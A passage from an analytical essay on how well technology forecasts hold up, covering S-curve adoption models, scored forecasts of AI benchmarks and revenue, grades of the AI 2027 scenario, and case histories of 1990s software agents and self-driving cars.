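*Y* is the current level of use, *L* is the ceiling at which growth stops, and *k* is the growth rate at the start. The shape parameter *β* controls how soon growth slows. A *β* of 1 gives the logistic curve, the symmetrical S-curve that forecasters often use. Wagenvoort found that about 2/3 worked better, which makes the curve slightly lopsided. Absolute growth then peaks when use reaches 46 percent of the ceiling, and use takes about 14 percent longer to rise from 50 to 90 percent of the ceiling than from 10 to 50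 percent.

After Wagenvoort rescaled each history to the same ceiling, starting growth rate and timing, this single curve, which has no trough, explained 93 percent of the variation. So among technologies that succeed, use generally keeps growing even if attention collapses or sales dip.

Fitting a curve in hindsight is much easier than forecasting, because early in a technology's life growth looks almost exponential and nobody knows the ceiling. Wagenvoort showed that the usual methods of fitting an S-curve tend to underestimate the ceiling, and that this bias can persist even after 30 percent of the curve is visible. An analyst who fits a curve to early data may therefore predict that growth will level off far too early.

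Wagenvoort and three co-authors dealt with this with Bayesian statistics. They started with plausible ranges for the ceiling, the growth rate and the size of the shocks, based partly on other technologies. They then gave more weight to the combinations that matched the data so far, and projected each one forward to get a probability for every future level of use.

*Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of this part of the thesis, reports a backtest of forecasts made when a technology had reached 5 percent of its eventual ceiling. Only 68 technologies had enough early data for this, but more could be tested from later starting points. The central forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, even when made from 5 percent and decades ahead.

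The team tested the ranges by recording the percentile of the forecast distribution at which each outcome landed. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of outcomes should land below the tenth percentile, half below the fiftieth, and so on. The actual shares were mostly within the margin expected from chance. The Gompertz curve, a popular alternative in which growth slows earlier, gave ranges that were far too narrow and too low. Wagenvoort's ranges were somewhat overconfident at the upper end, so the team widened them. They used the backtest results to decide by how much, so the good calibration of the widened ranges still needs checking on new technologies.

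The method can also estimate where a technology is on its curve today, as Gartner's analysts try to do. Wagenvoort's 90 percent ranges put solar power at 0.3 to 14 percent of its eventual ceiling and wind power at 12 to 63 percent. For solar in 2050, the thesis gives a 90 percent range of 13 to 470 petawatt-hours a year, while the newer paper gives 18 to 290. The world generated 31 petawatt-hours of electricity from all sources in 2024. Both ranges imply enormous growth in solar power, but the drop in the upper limit within a year shows that a range also depends on the modeller's choices.

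### What a probability distribution adds

When Gartner forecasts that a technology will reach the plateau in "2 to 5 years", it gives no probability. If 60 percent of such forecasts came true, a reader could not tell whether Gartner had been overconfident, because Gartner may have expected 60 percent or 95 percent to come true.

The solar forecast gave a 95 percent chance that modules would be cheaper in 2030 than in 2013, and a reader can score that prediction with a Brier score. The same distribution gives a probability for any other price or year, so a reader can check many predictions from one forecast.

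### Technologies missing from the data

These error bands apply to the kinds of technology that researchers tested. Of the 53 technologies in Farmer and Lafond's backtest, 39 were chemicals or metals, four were computer hardware or electronic components, and none was software. Lafond and colleagues, who used heavily overlapping data, warn of "a strong sample bias". Their data come from published studies of cost curves, and people rarely publish a cost curve for a product that never improved.

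Farmer and Lafond also removed 13 technologies that had not clearly improved, including nuclear electricity. They judged improvement from the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Someone using the rule in 1975 might well have included nuclear electricity.

Wagenvoort's sample is even more selective, since it contains only technologies that reached at least 80 percent of their ceiling. It shows how fast successful technologies spread, so a forecaster has to estimate the chance of success separately. Suppose the method gives a technology a 70 percent chance of reaching a third of its market within five years if it eventually succeeds. If only 40 percent of comparable technologies succeed, and the failures never reach a third of their market, the overall chance is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28 percent.

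Trends can also break. Farmer and Lafond's data include several clear breaks, so their error bands already allow for breaks of the usual size and frequency. The bands are less reliable for events unlike any in the data, particularly if the record is short. With five yearly changes, the estimated drift depends only on the first and last points, so an unusual year at either end can distort it badly. Progress can speed up or slow down after a break. Nagy and colleagues note that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so a constant rate is a reasonable assumption only over shorter ones.

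Even a correct forecast of a technology's price may not show what it will cost to use or how good it will be. The price of a solar module excludes installation and the storage needed to supply power at night. The price of a television set does not reflect improvements in picture quality. The error formula works for any roughly exponential trend, including the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, but its error bands would apply only to the agents' test results.

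## Scored forecasts of AI progress

The rules in those backtests extend a series of past numbers, but most forecasts of AI are people's judgements, which nobody can score until they come due. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Longer-range forecasts are also unstable. The review cites a large survey of experts whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey taken a year before.

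The forecasts that have come due are about nearer and narrower things, such as test scores, companies' revenue and opinion polls.

### A tournament that ended before ChatGPT

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. Some were experts on a particular risk, such as AI or climate change. Others were *superforecasters*, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the tournament ended.

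By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that occurred. The first three are scores on standard tests, and the fourth is a gold-level performance in July 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
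|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If each result counts as a yes-or-no event, these figures give the superforecasters a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 score from always saying 50 percent. But the misses are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones, because rapid progress in language models was behind all four results, and anyone who failed to foresee it in 2022 was likely to miss every one.

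Participants made the opposite mistake about climate technology, overestimating its progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

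In both fields, the experts expected more of the technology than the superforecasters did. Their higher expectations made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, which may help explain why the two groups' overall accuracy was nearly identical.

Individual superforecasters and experts also failed to beat two simple rules: assume nothing will change, or assume the current trend will continue. The median of all the participants' forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. The institute attributes this to the many questions about rare events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule would have forecast AI test scores very badly, so its success depends on the mix of questions. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse than the participants, so knowledge still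 helped.

The institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, so a good record up to 2025 is little reason to trust someone's forecasts for 2100.

### Test scores one year ahead

Around the end of 2024, 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025 in a survey by the online publication AI Digest. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped analyse the results. AI Digest recruited participants mainly through social media and its newsletter, and they were not typical of experts or the public. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

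They forecast the best score that any AI system would reach on each of five benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The last column of the table shows the gain that the median participant expected as a percentage of the actual gain, so 100 percent is a perfect forecast.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain as a share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
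| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 177% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |

RE-Bench has no percentage scale. A score of 1 on it matches a strong solution by human experts.

Epoch AI considers the forecasts basically right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath and fairly close on OSWorld and SWE-bench Verified. That is generous for SWE-bench Verified, where the forecast was only seven points too high but participants predicted nearly twice the progress that occurred. Judging by the reasons some participants gave, the Cybench forecast was probably too low because they called the tasks hard without extending the existing trend, and because they thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores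 that might suggest their models were good at hacking.

The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2 to 24 percent and on SWE-bench Verified from 55 to 71.7 percent. The median FrontierMath forecast was about 30 percent too low before the announcement and about 10 percent too high after it. Pooling the two groups' forecasts nearly cancelled these errors.

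Detailed knowledge of the test did not always make forecasts more accurate. The Epoch AI analyst who wrote up the survey had expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50 percent by the end of the year. The analyst thought even 75 percent was possible if models could solve most of the graduate-level problems, which make up half the test.

A little over a third of participants also gave ranges that they thought were 80 percent likely to contain the result. Between 70 and 87 percent of the ranges contained it, depending on the benchmark, averaging 81 percent across the five. This is excellent calibration, although everyone forecast the same five outcomes, so a single surprise like o3 could have made most of the ranges for one benchmark wrong.

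Some of the results are uncertain too. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from before and after are not strictly comparable. The final RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven problems, and untested newer models might have scored higher.

### Revenue, risk ratings and public concern

The same forecasters greatly underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.) Only 58 percent of their 80 percent confidence ranges contained the actual figure.

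About half of this error came from an outdated starting figure. The organisers told participants that the companies' revenue was $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part dated from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median participant expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the supplied figure, and the same growth from the correct figure would have given $21.8 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth, as revenue rose about 4.8-fold in a year.

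The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, made both kinds of mistake. In the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark but predicting too little revenue, about $17 billion. Cotra notes that this reverses the conventional wisdom that people underestimate test scores and overestimate practical usefulness. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, because what customers pay can differ from what they gain.

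Participants overestimated public concern about technology. In late 2024, about 0.4 percent of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2 percent, and the result was about 0.6 percent.

The participants also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the dangers its models posed. The medians were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for models acting autonomously and 30 percent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three, which gives the medians a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50 percent each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. The results depended partly on what OpenAI chose to report, and some participants expected it to be more reluctant than it was.

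### Grading the *AI 2027* scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI agents take over coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that lead author Daniel Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year for an explosion in AI capability. His median at the time was 2028, so he thought events would more likely than not happen later than in the story.

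*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) puts progress on the AI 2027 scenario's numerical predictions at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that speed, events that the scenario places two years away would take about three.

The biggest early miss was on SWE-bench Verified. In the scenario, the best score rose from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5 percent, less than a fifth of the expected gain. The revenue forecast was closer, with OpenAI's annualised revenue reaching about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the forecast June.

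The 65 percent depends on how the group combined its results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which mostly grew as predicted. The group averaged by category so that these seven would not dominate the result. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent.

One forecast of AI agents' *time horizon* received two very different grades because its published graph contained an error. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this on software tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the forecast's underlying model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The lower figure is the fairer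 grade for the forecast because readers saw the published curve, though the higher figure is better evidence about the model.

The group also got a low grade for its forecast of *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software work in AI research, but this had little to do with events in 2025. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade was low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the starting level of uplift.

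The story's descriptions of agents held up well. It described general-purpose assistants for errands like ordering food struggling to find users in 2025, while specialised coding agents began to change how programmers worked. The group judged both descriptions correct. By September 2025 the coding agent Claude Code was earning revenue at a rate of more than $500 million a year. But descriptions like these are open to interpretation, and the group graded itself. It conceded that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true before publication.

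An outside assessment, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), estimated that reality was only about one month behind the scenario in September 2025. The predictions it checked were for August, four months after the scenario was published, so a one-month delay means progress had run at about 80 percent of the expected pace, which is closer to the other assessment than "one month behind" suggests.

Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may come from dropping the old predictions for mid-2025, which included the large miss on SWE-bench Verified. But the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports that coding agents had improved faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months. The group's forecasts had moved later during 2025, but Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a leading company's programmers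 then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Its largest remaining error was on public concern, as in the AI Digest survey. It also wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would consolidate the country's AI projects by mid-2026.

Three AI Futures Project staff members ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the AI Digest forecasting survey, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Staff could choose whether to share their names, so these three may not be typical. All three did worst, relative to other participants, on benchmarks where they had expected too much progress.

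*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard* (2026) judged three of the essay's main predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. Predictions that are on track can still fail, so these counts are not a final hit rate.

### Predictions about the industry

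The longest scored record comes from State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. It counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025.

The hit rate is 48 percent if partial hits count as misses, 57 percent if they count as half and 67 percent if they count in full. The writers grade their own forecasts, but they publish a reason for each grade and don't edit the original wording, so readers can dispute the grades.

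Fye and colleagues found a lower hit rate, but they counted a one-year forecast as correct only if the event happened within about four months of the predicted date. The State of AI report counts a forecast as correct if the event happens at any time before the deadline.

The writers argue that 48 percent is better than it looks because many of their predictions are about unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular takeover. This is reasonable, but they did not give probabilities, and nobody recorded what odds other informed people would have given, which is also true of Kahn and Wiener's list.

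Their latest batch, from 2025, had two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Chance could explain the drop from their earlier hit rate of 53 percent. A forecaster with a true hit rate of 53 percent would get two or fewer hits out of ten about 4 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one such year in eight yearly batches is roughly one in four.

Counting partial hits as half, the predictions scored 75 percent on companies' products and adoption, 63 percent on research, 44 percent on hardware, and 38 percent on both investment and geopolitics, which had only four predictions each. Many of the misses were early rather than wrong. In 2018 the writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. It did not, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls.

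### Forecasts that 2026 has tested

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years. Events nearly overtook one of the panel's forecasts while people were still making it.

Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel predicted the longest time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year at an 80 percent success rate. The best agent had a horizon of 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, METR published a horizon of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's median and about 0.3 hours below the experts'.

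The 1.5-hour starting point was out of date in the same way as the AI Digest revenue figure. The AI Futures Project dates the Mythos preview to April 7, almost two weeks before the survey opened, but METR hadn't published its measurement yet. Some of the apparent failure to predict progress therefore came from not knowing how much had already happened.

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at a 50 percent success rate would rise from just under five hours to 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 percent range of 15 to about 40 hours. The next month, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, which meant that more than half of the expected doublings had happened in less than three months. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed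 that the true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

METR's estimate was very uncertain, however, because few of its test tasks were long enough to challenge the model. The 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the previous record. Cotra's stronger evidence was that the model could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours.

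Cotra's forecast of $110 billion for the three companies' annualised revenue is for December, so it cannot be scored yet. The forecasts in AI Digest's survey for 2026, which closed to new forecasts on January 25, cannot be scored yet either.

### OpenAI's research intern

Leaders of AI companies often predict what agents will do by a given date, but few of these predictions are precise enough to grade. One exception came in October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

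Altman's statement is better graded as the company's goal, because a claim that something is plausible could hardly fail, even if the thing never happens. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that by March 2026 OpenAI was describing the intern as a system for tasks that would take a person a few days, so OpenAI set that part of the definition before it saw the result.

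On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that the company relied on its own metrics.

Some of those metrics measure use rather than ability. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work in OpenAI's research organisation for every day worked by a person, which could happen even if much of the work were poor. Agents' success rate on researchers' tasks is more relevant evidence of ability, and it generally rose between January and July, including on harder tasks. OpenAI used an AI system to judge success and excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

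Over the previous six months, people had also stepped in to help the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the announcement, since an intern who works "under human direction" may ask for guidance, but it means that OpenAI met a fairly modest definition. As worded, the goal should count as a hit for capability, achieved on time, though the company graded itself. Anyone who took it as a promise of agents that can work alone for several days would be less satisfied.

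A developer has some advantages in forecasting its own product, because it can put more people on a goal and choose how to measure success. The German fuel cell manufacturers had these advantages too, but still missed their launch dates.

### Why the errors run in different directions

Whether a forecast of a test score turns out too high or too low depends partly on how close the score already is to its ceiling. Scores on SWE-bench Verified had already reached about 72 percent after o3, and the models Epoch AI had run on it by the end of 2025 had together solved only 87 percent of its problems, so forecasts that extended the earlier climb were likely to be too high. FrontierMath scores started at 2 percent, which left room for one new model to add 22 points, and people who made forecasts before that model came out guessed too low.

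Revenue is not close to any upper limit, and errors in forecasting its growth compound. A forecast of 3.4-fold annual growth when actual growth is 4.8-fold is 28 percent too low after one year, and about half the true figure if the error is repeated for a second year. Revenue depends on how much each customer uses as well as on the number of customers. By August 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay. Few customers use nearly that much, but it shows how revenue from agents could grow quickly even if most firms were slow to adopt them.

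The poll on public concern counts what people name as the country's most important problem, so someone can become much more worried about AI without affecting the result, as long as they worry more about prices or immigration. For this reason, the AI Futures Project wonders whether it should have chosen another measure. People who think about AI all day may also overestimate how much everyone else does, and the poll can't distinguish between the two explanations.

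Forecasts of events that required governments, investors or builders to act often put those events too early. Cheap hydrogen, carbon capture and China's consolidation of its AI projects are examples, and the State of AI predictions were least accurate on hardware, investment and geopolitics. There are too few cases to estimate a typical delay. But better software alone could not have brought about any of these events, whereas it can raise a test score within weeks.

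The choice of forecasters also matters, though less clearly than it seems. The AI Digest participants forecast benchmark scores much more accurately than the superforecasters of 2022, but they were forecasting one year ahead with access to recent scores, while the tournament's participants were forecasting almost three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. Superforecasters are not always more sceptical than experts. In the 2026 panel, their median date for agents that complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'.

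About half of AI Digest's questions were on tests related to AI research, because its organisers wanted to see whether AI was on the way to automating that research. The 421 participants look well informed on those questions, but their forecasts were far too low for revenue and far too high for public concern, so how accurate they appear depends on which questions the organisers chose.

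## Case histories: software agents in the 1990s and self-driving cars

Most scored forecasts of AI cover a year or two, which is too short to show how long it takes to get from an impressive demonstration to a product ordinary customers use. Two earlier autonomous technologies have longer records. Software agents became fashionable in 1994 and had few users ten years later. Self-driving cars completed a mock city course in 2007, and by 2016 carmakers were promising to have them in service within five years.

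### The agents of the 1990s

A software agent was a program meant to do tasks for its owner over a computer network. In a 1995 BusinessWeek article, Amy Cortese wrote that an agent could search the net for the best 30-year mortgage and order the application form.

The market research firm Ovum forecast that agent software would be worth at least $3.9 billion in the United States and Europe by 2000, up from about $476 million in 1995. Another British forecast had the world market growing from $37 million in 1994 to $2.6 billion in 2000. The first forecast implies growth of about 52 percent a year, and the second implies that the market would double every year. Their starting figures are a year apart but differ by a factor of 13, presumably because the forecasters counted different products as agents.

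In 1996 Hyacinth Nwana, a researcher at British Telecom, warned that any information-based organisation that didn't invest in agents "may be committing commercial hara-kiri". Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025) comment in *Semantic Web And Software Agents* that the companies that did invest perhaps harmed themselves instead. By 1999 Nwana had come to a similar view. In *A Perspective on Software Agents Research*, he and Ndumu, who were building agents themselves, found "hardly any deployed multi-agent systems" and questioned how much the field had progressed since 1994. A follow-up article, *Special issue perspectives on intelligent agents research one year later*, noted that two other reviews from 1999 were also somewhat pessimistic.

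### Why the errands were hard

Nwana and Ndumu illustrated the difficulty with a trip from a town near London to the American east coast. A personal travel agent program would have to find the airlines' and hotels' systems, exchange messages with them, and interpret the words in those messages the same way they did. "First leg" is clear to a travel company but might mean something else to another program. Most of the information was in old databases that were not designed to exchange data with outside software. The program would then have to plan the journey and watch for strikes and bad weather that might disrupt it.

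Researchers had made good progress on planning, much of it before 1994, but had neglected the other problems. These were tedious, and no laboratory could solve them alone because many organisations had to adopt the same standards or adapt their systems. Engineers field-tested an agent-based air traffic control system at Sydney airport, but the airport dropped it, partly because of old software and politics.

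Personal assistants had a different problem. Pattie Maes of MIT had proposed agents that would watch people work, learn their habits and suggest better ways of doing things. Nwana and Ndumu pointed out that a simple task hardly needs such an assistant, while to help with a complicated one, the assistant must deeply understand both the task and the user. They found Microsoft's animated paper clip annoying most of the time. Researchers fell back on programs that recommended films or CDs from a profile of the user, which did work as prototypes.

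The next plan was to change the web so that simple programs could process it. In 2001 Tim Berners-Lee (the web's inventor), James Hendler and Ora Lassila described a *Semantic Web*, in which publishers would label the facts on their pages in a machine-readable form. An agent could then use the labels to tell a price from a date. Standards bodies produced the languages for this, but few publishers used them as the plan required.

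Pitkäranta and Hyvönen blame the complexity of the logical languages and their mismatch with ordinary databases. If a flight is missing from an airline's database, the airline's software treats it as nonexistent, while a Semantic Web program treats its existence as unknown. A commenter on The Noisy Channel's *Is SOA Enabling Intelligent Agents?* (2008) pointed to money as another obstacle, arguing that few companies had worked out how to make any by opening their databases, so they had little reason to label the contents for other people's agents.

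People in the field disagreed even about whether agents had failed. Hendler (2007), in *Where Are All the Intelligent Agents?*, wrote that there had been much talk and "few real-world implementations". McBurney and Luck (2007), in *The Agents Are All Busy Doing Stuff!*, replied that agent technologies were pervasive. Both could be right if agent techniques had become part of ordinary business software but the independent assistants predicted in the 1990s had not appeared. Whether a forecaster records a success or a failure therefore depends on whether they count the techniques or the assistants.

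### Following agents through Gartner's charts

Two partial accounts of Gartner's first chart, from 1995, don't mention intelligent agents, though agents may have been among the entries they leave out. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) puts wireless communications and the "information superhighway" near the peak, with virtual reality and video conferencing heading for the trough. Machine Learning Times adds three more entries, none of them agents.

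*The Gartner Emerging Technologies Hype Cycle 2006* (2006), a blog post, reports that the "semantic web" on Gartner's 2005 chart became the "corporate semantic web" on the 2006 chart. Gartner put the corporate version at the peak and the public one in the trough, and expected both to reach the plateau in five to ten years, between 2011 and 2016.

In 2020 Gartner placed "ontologies and graphs", which covers much of the same technology as the corporate semantic web, in the trough. Wallace (2020), in *Ontologies and Graphs in the Hype Cycle*, a message to a Semantic Web mailing list, countered that many large companies were already "quietly productive" with it. Wallace worked for a firm that sold such projects. In 2024 Gartner named knowledge graphs, databases of linked facts that grew out of the Semantic Web, as one of the two fastest movers on its AI chart, but still put them two to five years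 from mainstream use. The 2006 estimate was therefore at least ten years too early if knowledge graphs count as the same technology, and if they don't, the corporate semantic web never arrived.

Software agents came back under several names. BigDATAwire (2025) reports that "autonomous agents" and "multiagent systems" first appeared on Gartner's emerging-technologies chart in 2024 and that "AI agents" replaced both a year later.

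### What ended the wait

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, removed much of the need for a specially labelled web because they can read pages written for people. An agent built on one can work out from context what "first leg" means on an airline's ordinary website. This ability came about thirty years after the buzz of 1994, mostly from research on neural networks. Someone tracking the adoption of Semantic Web standards in 2015 would have had no reason to expect useful agents within ten years.

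Research on the older approach had continued all that time. According to Pitkäranta and Hyvönen, Google Scholar finds 463 results for "software agents" from 1990 to 1994 and 6,320 from 1995 to 1999. Every five-year period since then has between 13,700 and 16,700. They treat such counts as rough, but the pattern resembles German fuel cells, where work also continued after the excitement faded.

Pitkäranta and Hyvönen also collected 16 illustrated histories of AI's booms and slumps. None showed software agents or the Semantic Web as a boom, and most treated the period as a slump. A forecaster who took past AI booms from those histories would leave out the one that most resembles today's, which is a clear case of survivorship bias.

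### Predictions about self-driving cars

Gartner moved autonomous vehicles to the peak of its hype cycle in August 2015. Fortune (2015) called them "the shiny plaything of the moment". *Gartner's 2015 Hype Cycle for Emerging Tech* (Compare the Cloud, 2015) cautioned that the cars "certainly won't be storming the roads next week". Companies made bolder and more precise predictions.

| Date | Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome |
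|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | Partly right: members of the public took trial rides from April 2017, with a safety driver |
| August 2013 | Nissan | Several self-driving models ready for the market by 2020 | Wrong: drivers still had to supervise Nissan's cars |
| August 2016 | Ford | Fully autonomous cars in a commercial ride service in 2021 | Wrong: Ford gave up on its self-driving partner, Argo AI, in 2022 |
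| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Autonomous cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Wrong: they provided almost none |
| November 2017 | General Motors | A driverless ride service in big cities in 2019 | Late: paid driverless rides began in 2022 |
| March 2018 | Waymo | Enough new cars for a million trips a day by about 2022 | Wrong: it had only a small service |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong: a small service opened in 2025, with a Tesla employee in each car |

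None of the seven predictions came true in full and on time. The sample is biased toward failures, because these predictions are among the best known, and journalists repeat failed promises more often than dull ones that came true. The companies also had reasons to sound confident, since they were competing for investors and engineers. Still, they made large errors even though they knew far more about the technology than outsiders did.

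A sceptical journalist did better by comparing self-driving cars with hybrids, which still made up only 3 percent of car sales after 15 years. GamesBeat's *Here are the five most over-hyped technologies of 2015, according to Gartner* (2015) predicted that self-driving cars would take years to become reliable and "probably decades" to be widely adopted. The comparison rests on a single case, and "years" is vague enough to be hard to get wrong, but the article took account of slow adoption, which most of the companies' predictions left out.

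Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, opened a paid service without safety drivers to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. A prediction that such a service would merely exist somewhere by the end of 2020 would therefore have been right. The worst errors were about scale. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, or about 57,000 a day, which is 6 percent of what it had hoped to provide around 2022.

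In China, Baidu's service had reached 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025. Together the two companies were providing about 93,000 rides a day. Uber was handling about 38 million trips a day in late 2025, including deliveries, so the two driverless services would have to grow a hundredfold to provide a quarter as many.

### How long the lag was

The length of the lag depends on which demonstration one finds convincing. In November 2007, six driverless vehicles finished the Urban Challenge, a race through mock city streets organised by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The paid service in Phoenix began 13 years later. But those vehicles drove on a closed course with few of the surprises of a real city. In October 2015, a blind man, Steve Mahan, rode alone in a Google car on public roads in Austin, five years before the paid service began.

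Wide use has taken longer still. In June 2024 Gartner placed autonomous vehicles on the slope of enlightenment and estimated that mainstream adoption was five to ten years away, or between 2029 and 2034. If that is right, wide use will come about 9 to 14 years after the first paid driverless service and 22 to 27 years after the Urban Challenge.

Self-driving cars fit the shape of the hype cycle reasonably well, with a peak in 2015, several years of closures and disappointment, and then a recovery. The cycle was less useful for timing. On a single 2024 chart, Gartner estimated that both multiagent systems and autonomous vehicles would take five to ten years to reach the plateau, although multiagent systems were at the very start of the curve and autonomous vehicles had been moving along it for about a decade.

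### Why driverless cars took so long

A car that handles 99 percent of situations correctly is a good demonstration and a dangerous taxi. People are also safer drivers than the news suggests. Americans die in road accidents at a rate of roughly 1.1 per 100 million miles driven. If a driverless fleet had the same rate *r*, the chance of it driving *n* miles without a death would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

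A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 percent confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. If its death rate per mile were the same as that of human drivers, *r*, it would have only a 5 percent chance of driving that far, about 3/*r* miles, without a death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND published this calculation in 2016, when no company had driven more than a few million miles. Minor crashes are more frequent, so they provide evidence sooner, but it is only indirect evidence about deaths. After each major change to the software, it is also unclear how much the earlier miles still count.

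Liability adds to the cost of a rare failure. A company that runs a driverless fleet is liable when one of its cars causes a crash, and that crash can stop the whole fleet, whereas a human driver who causes a crash is usually liable along with an insurer, and other drivers carry on. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, General Motors' driverless subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had withheld information about the crash. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

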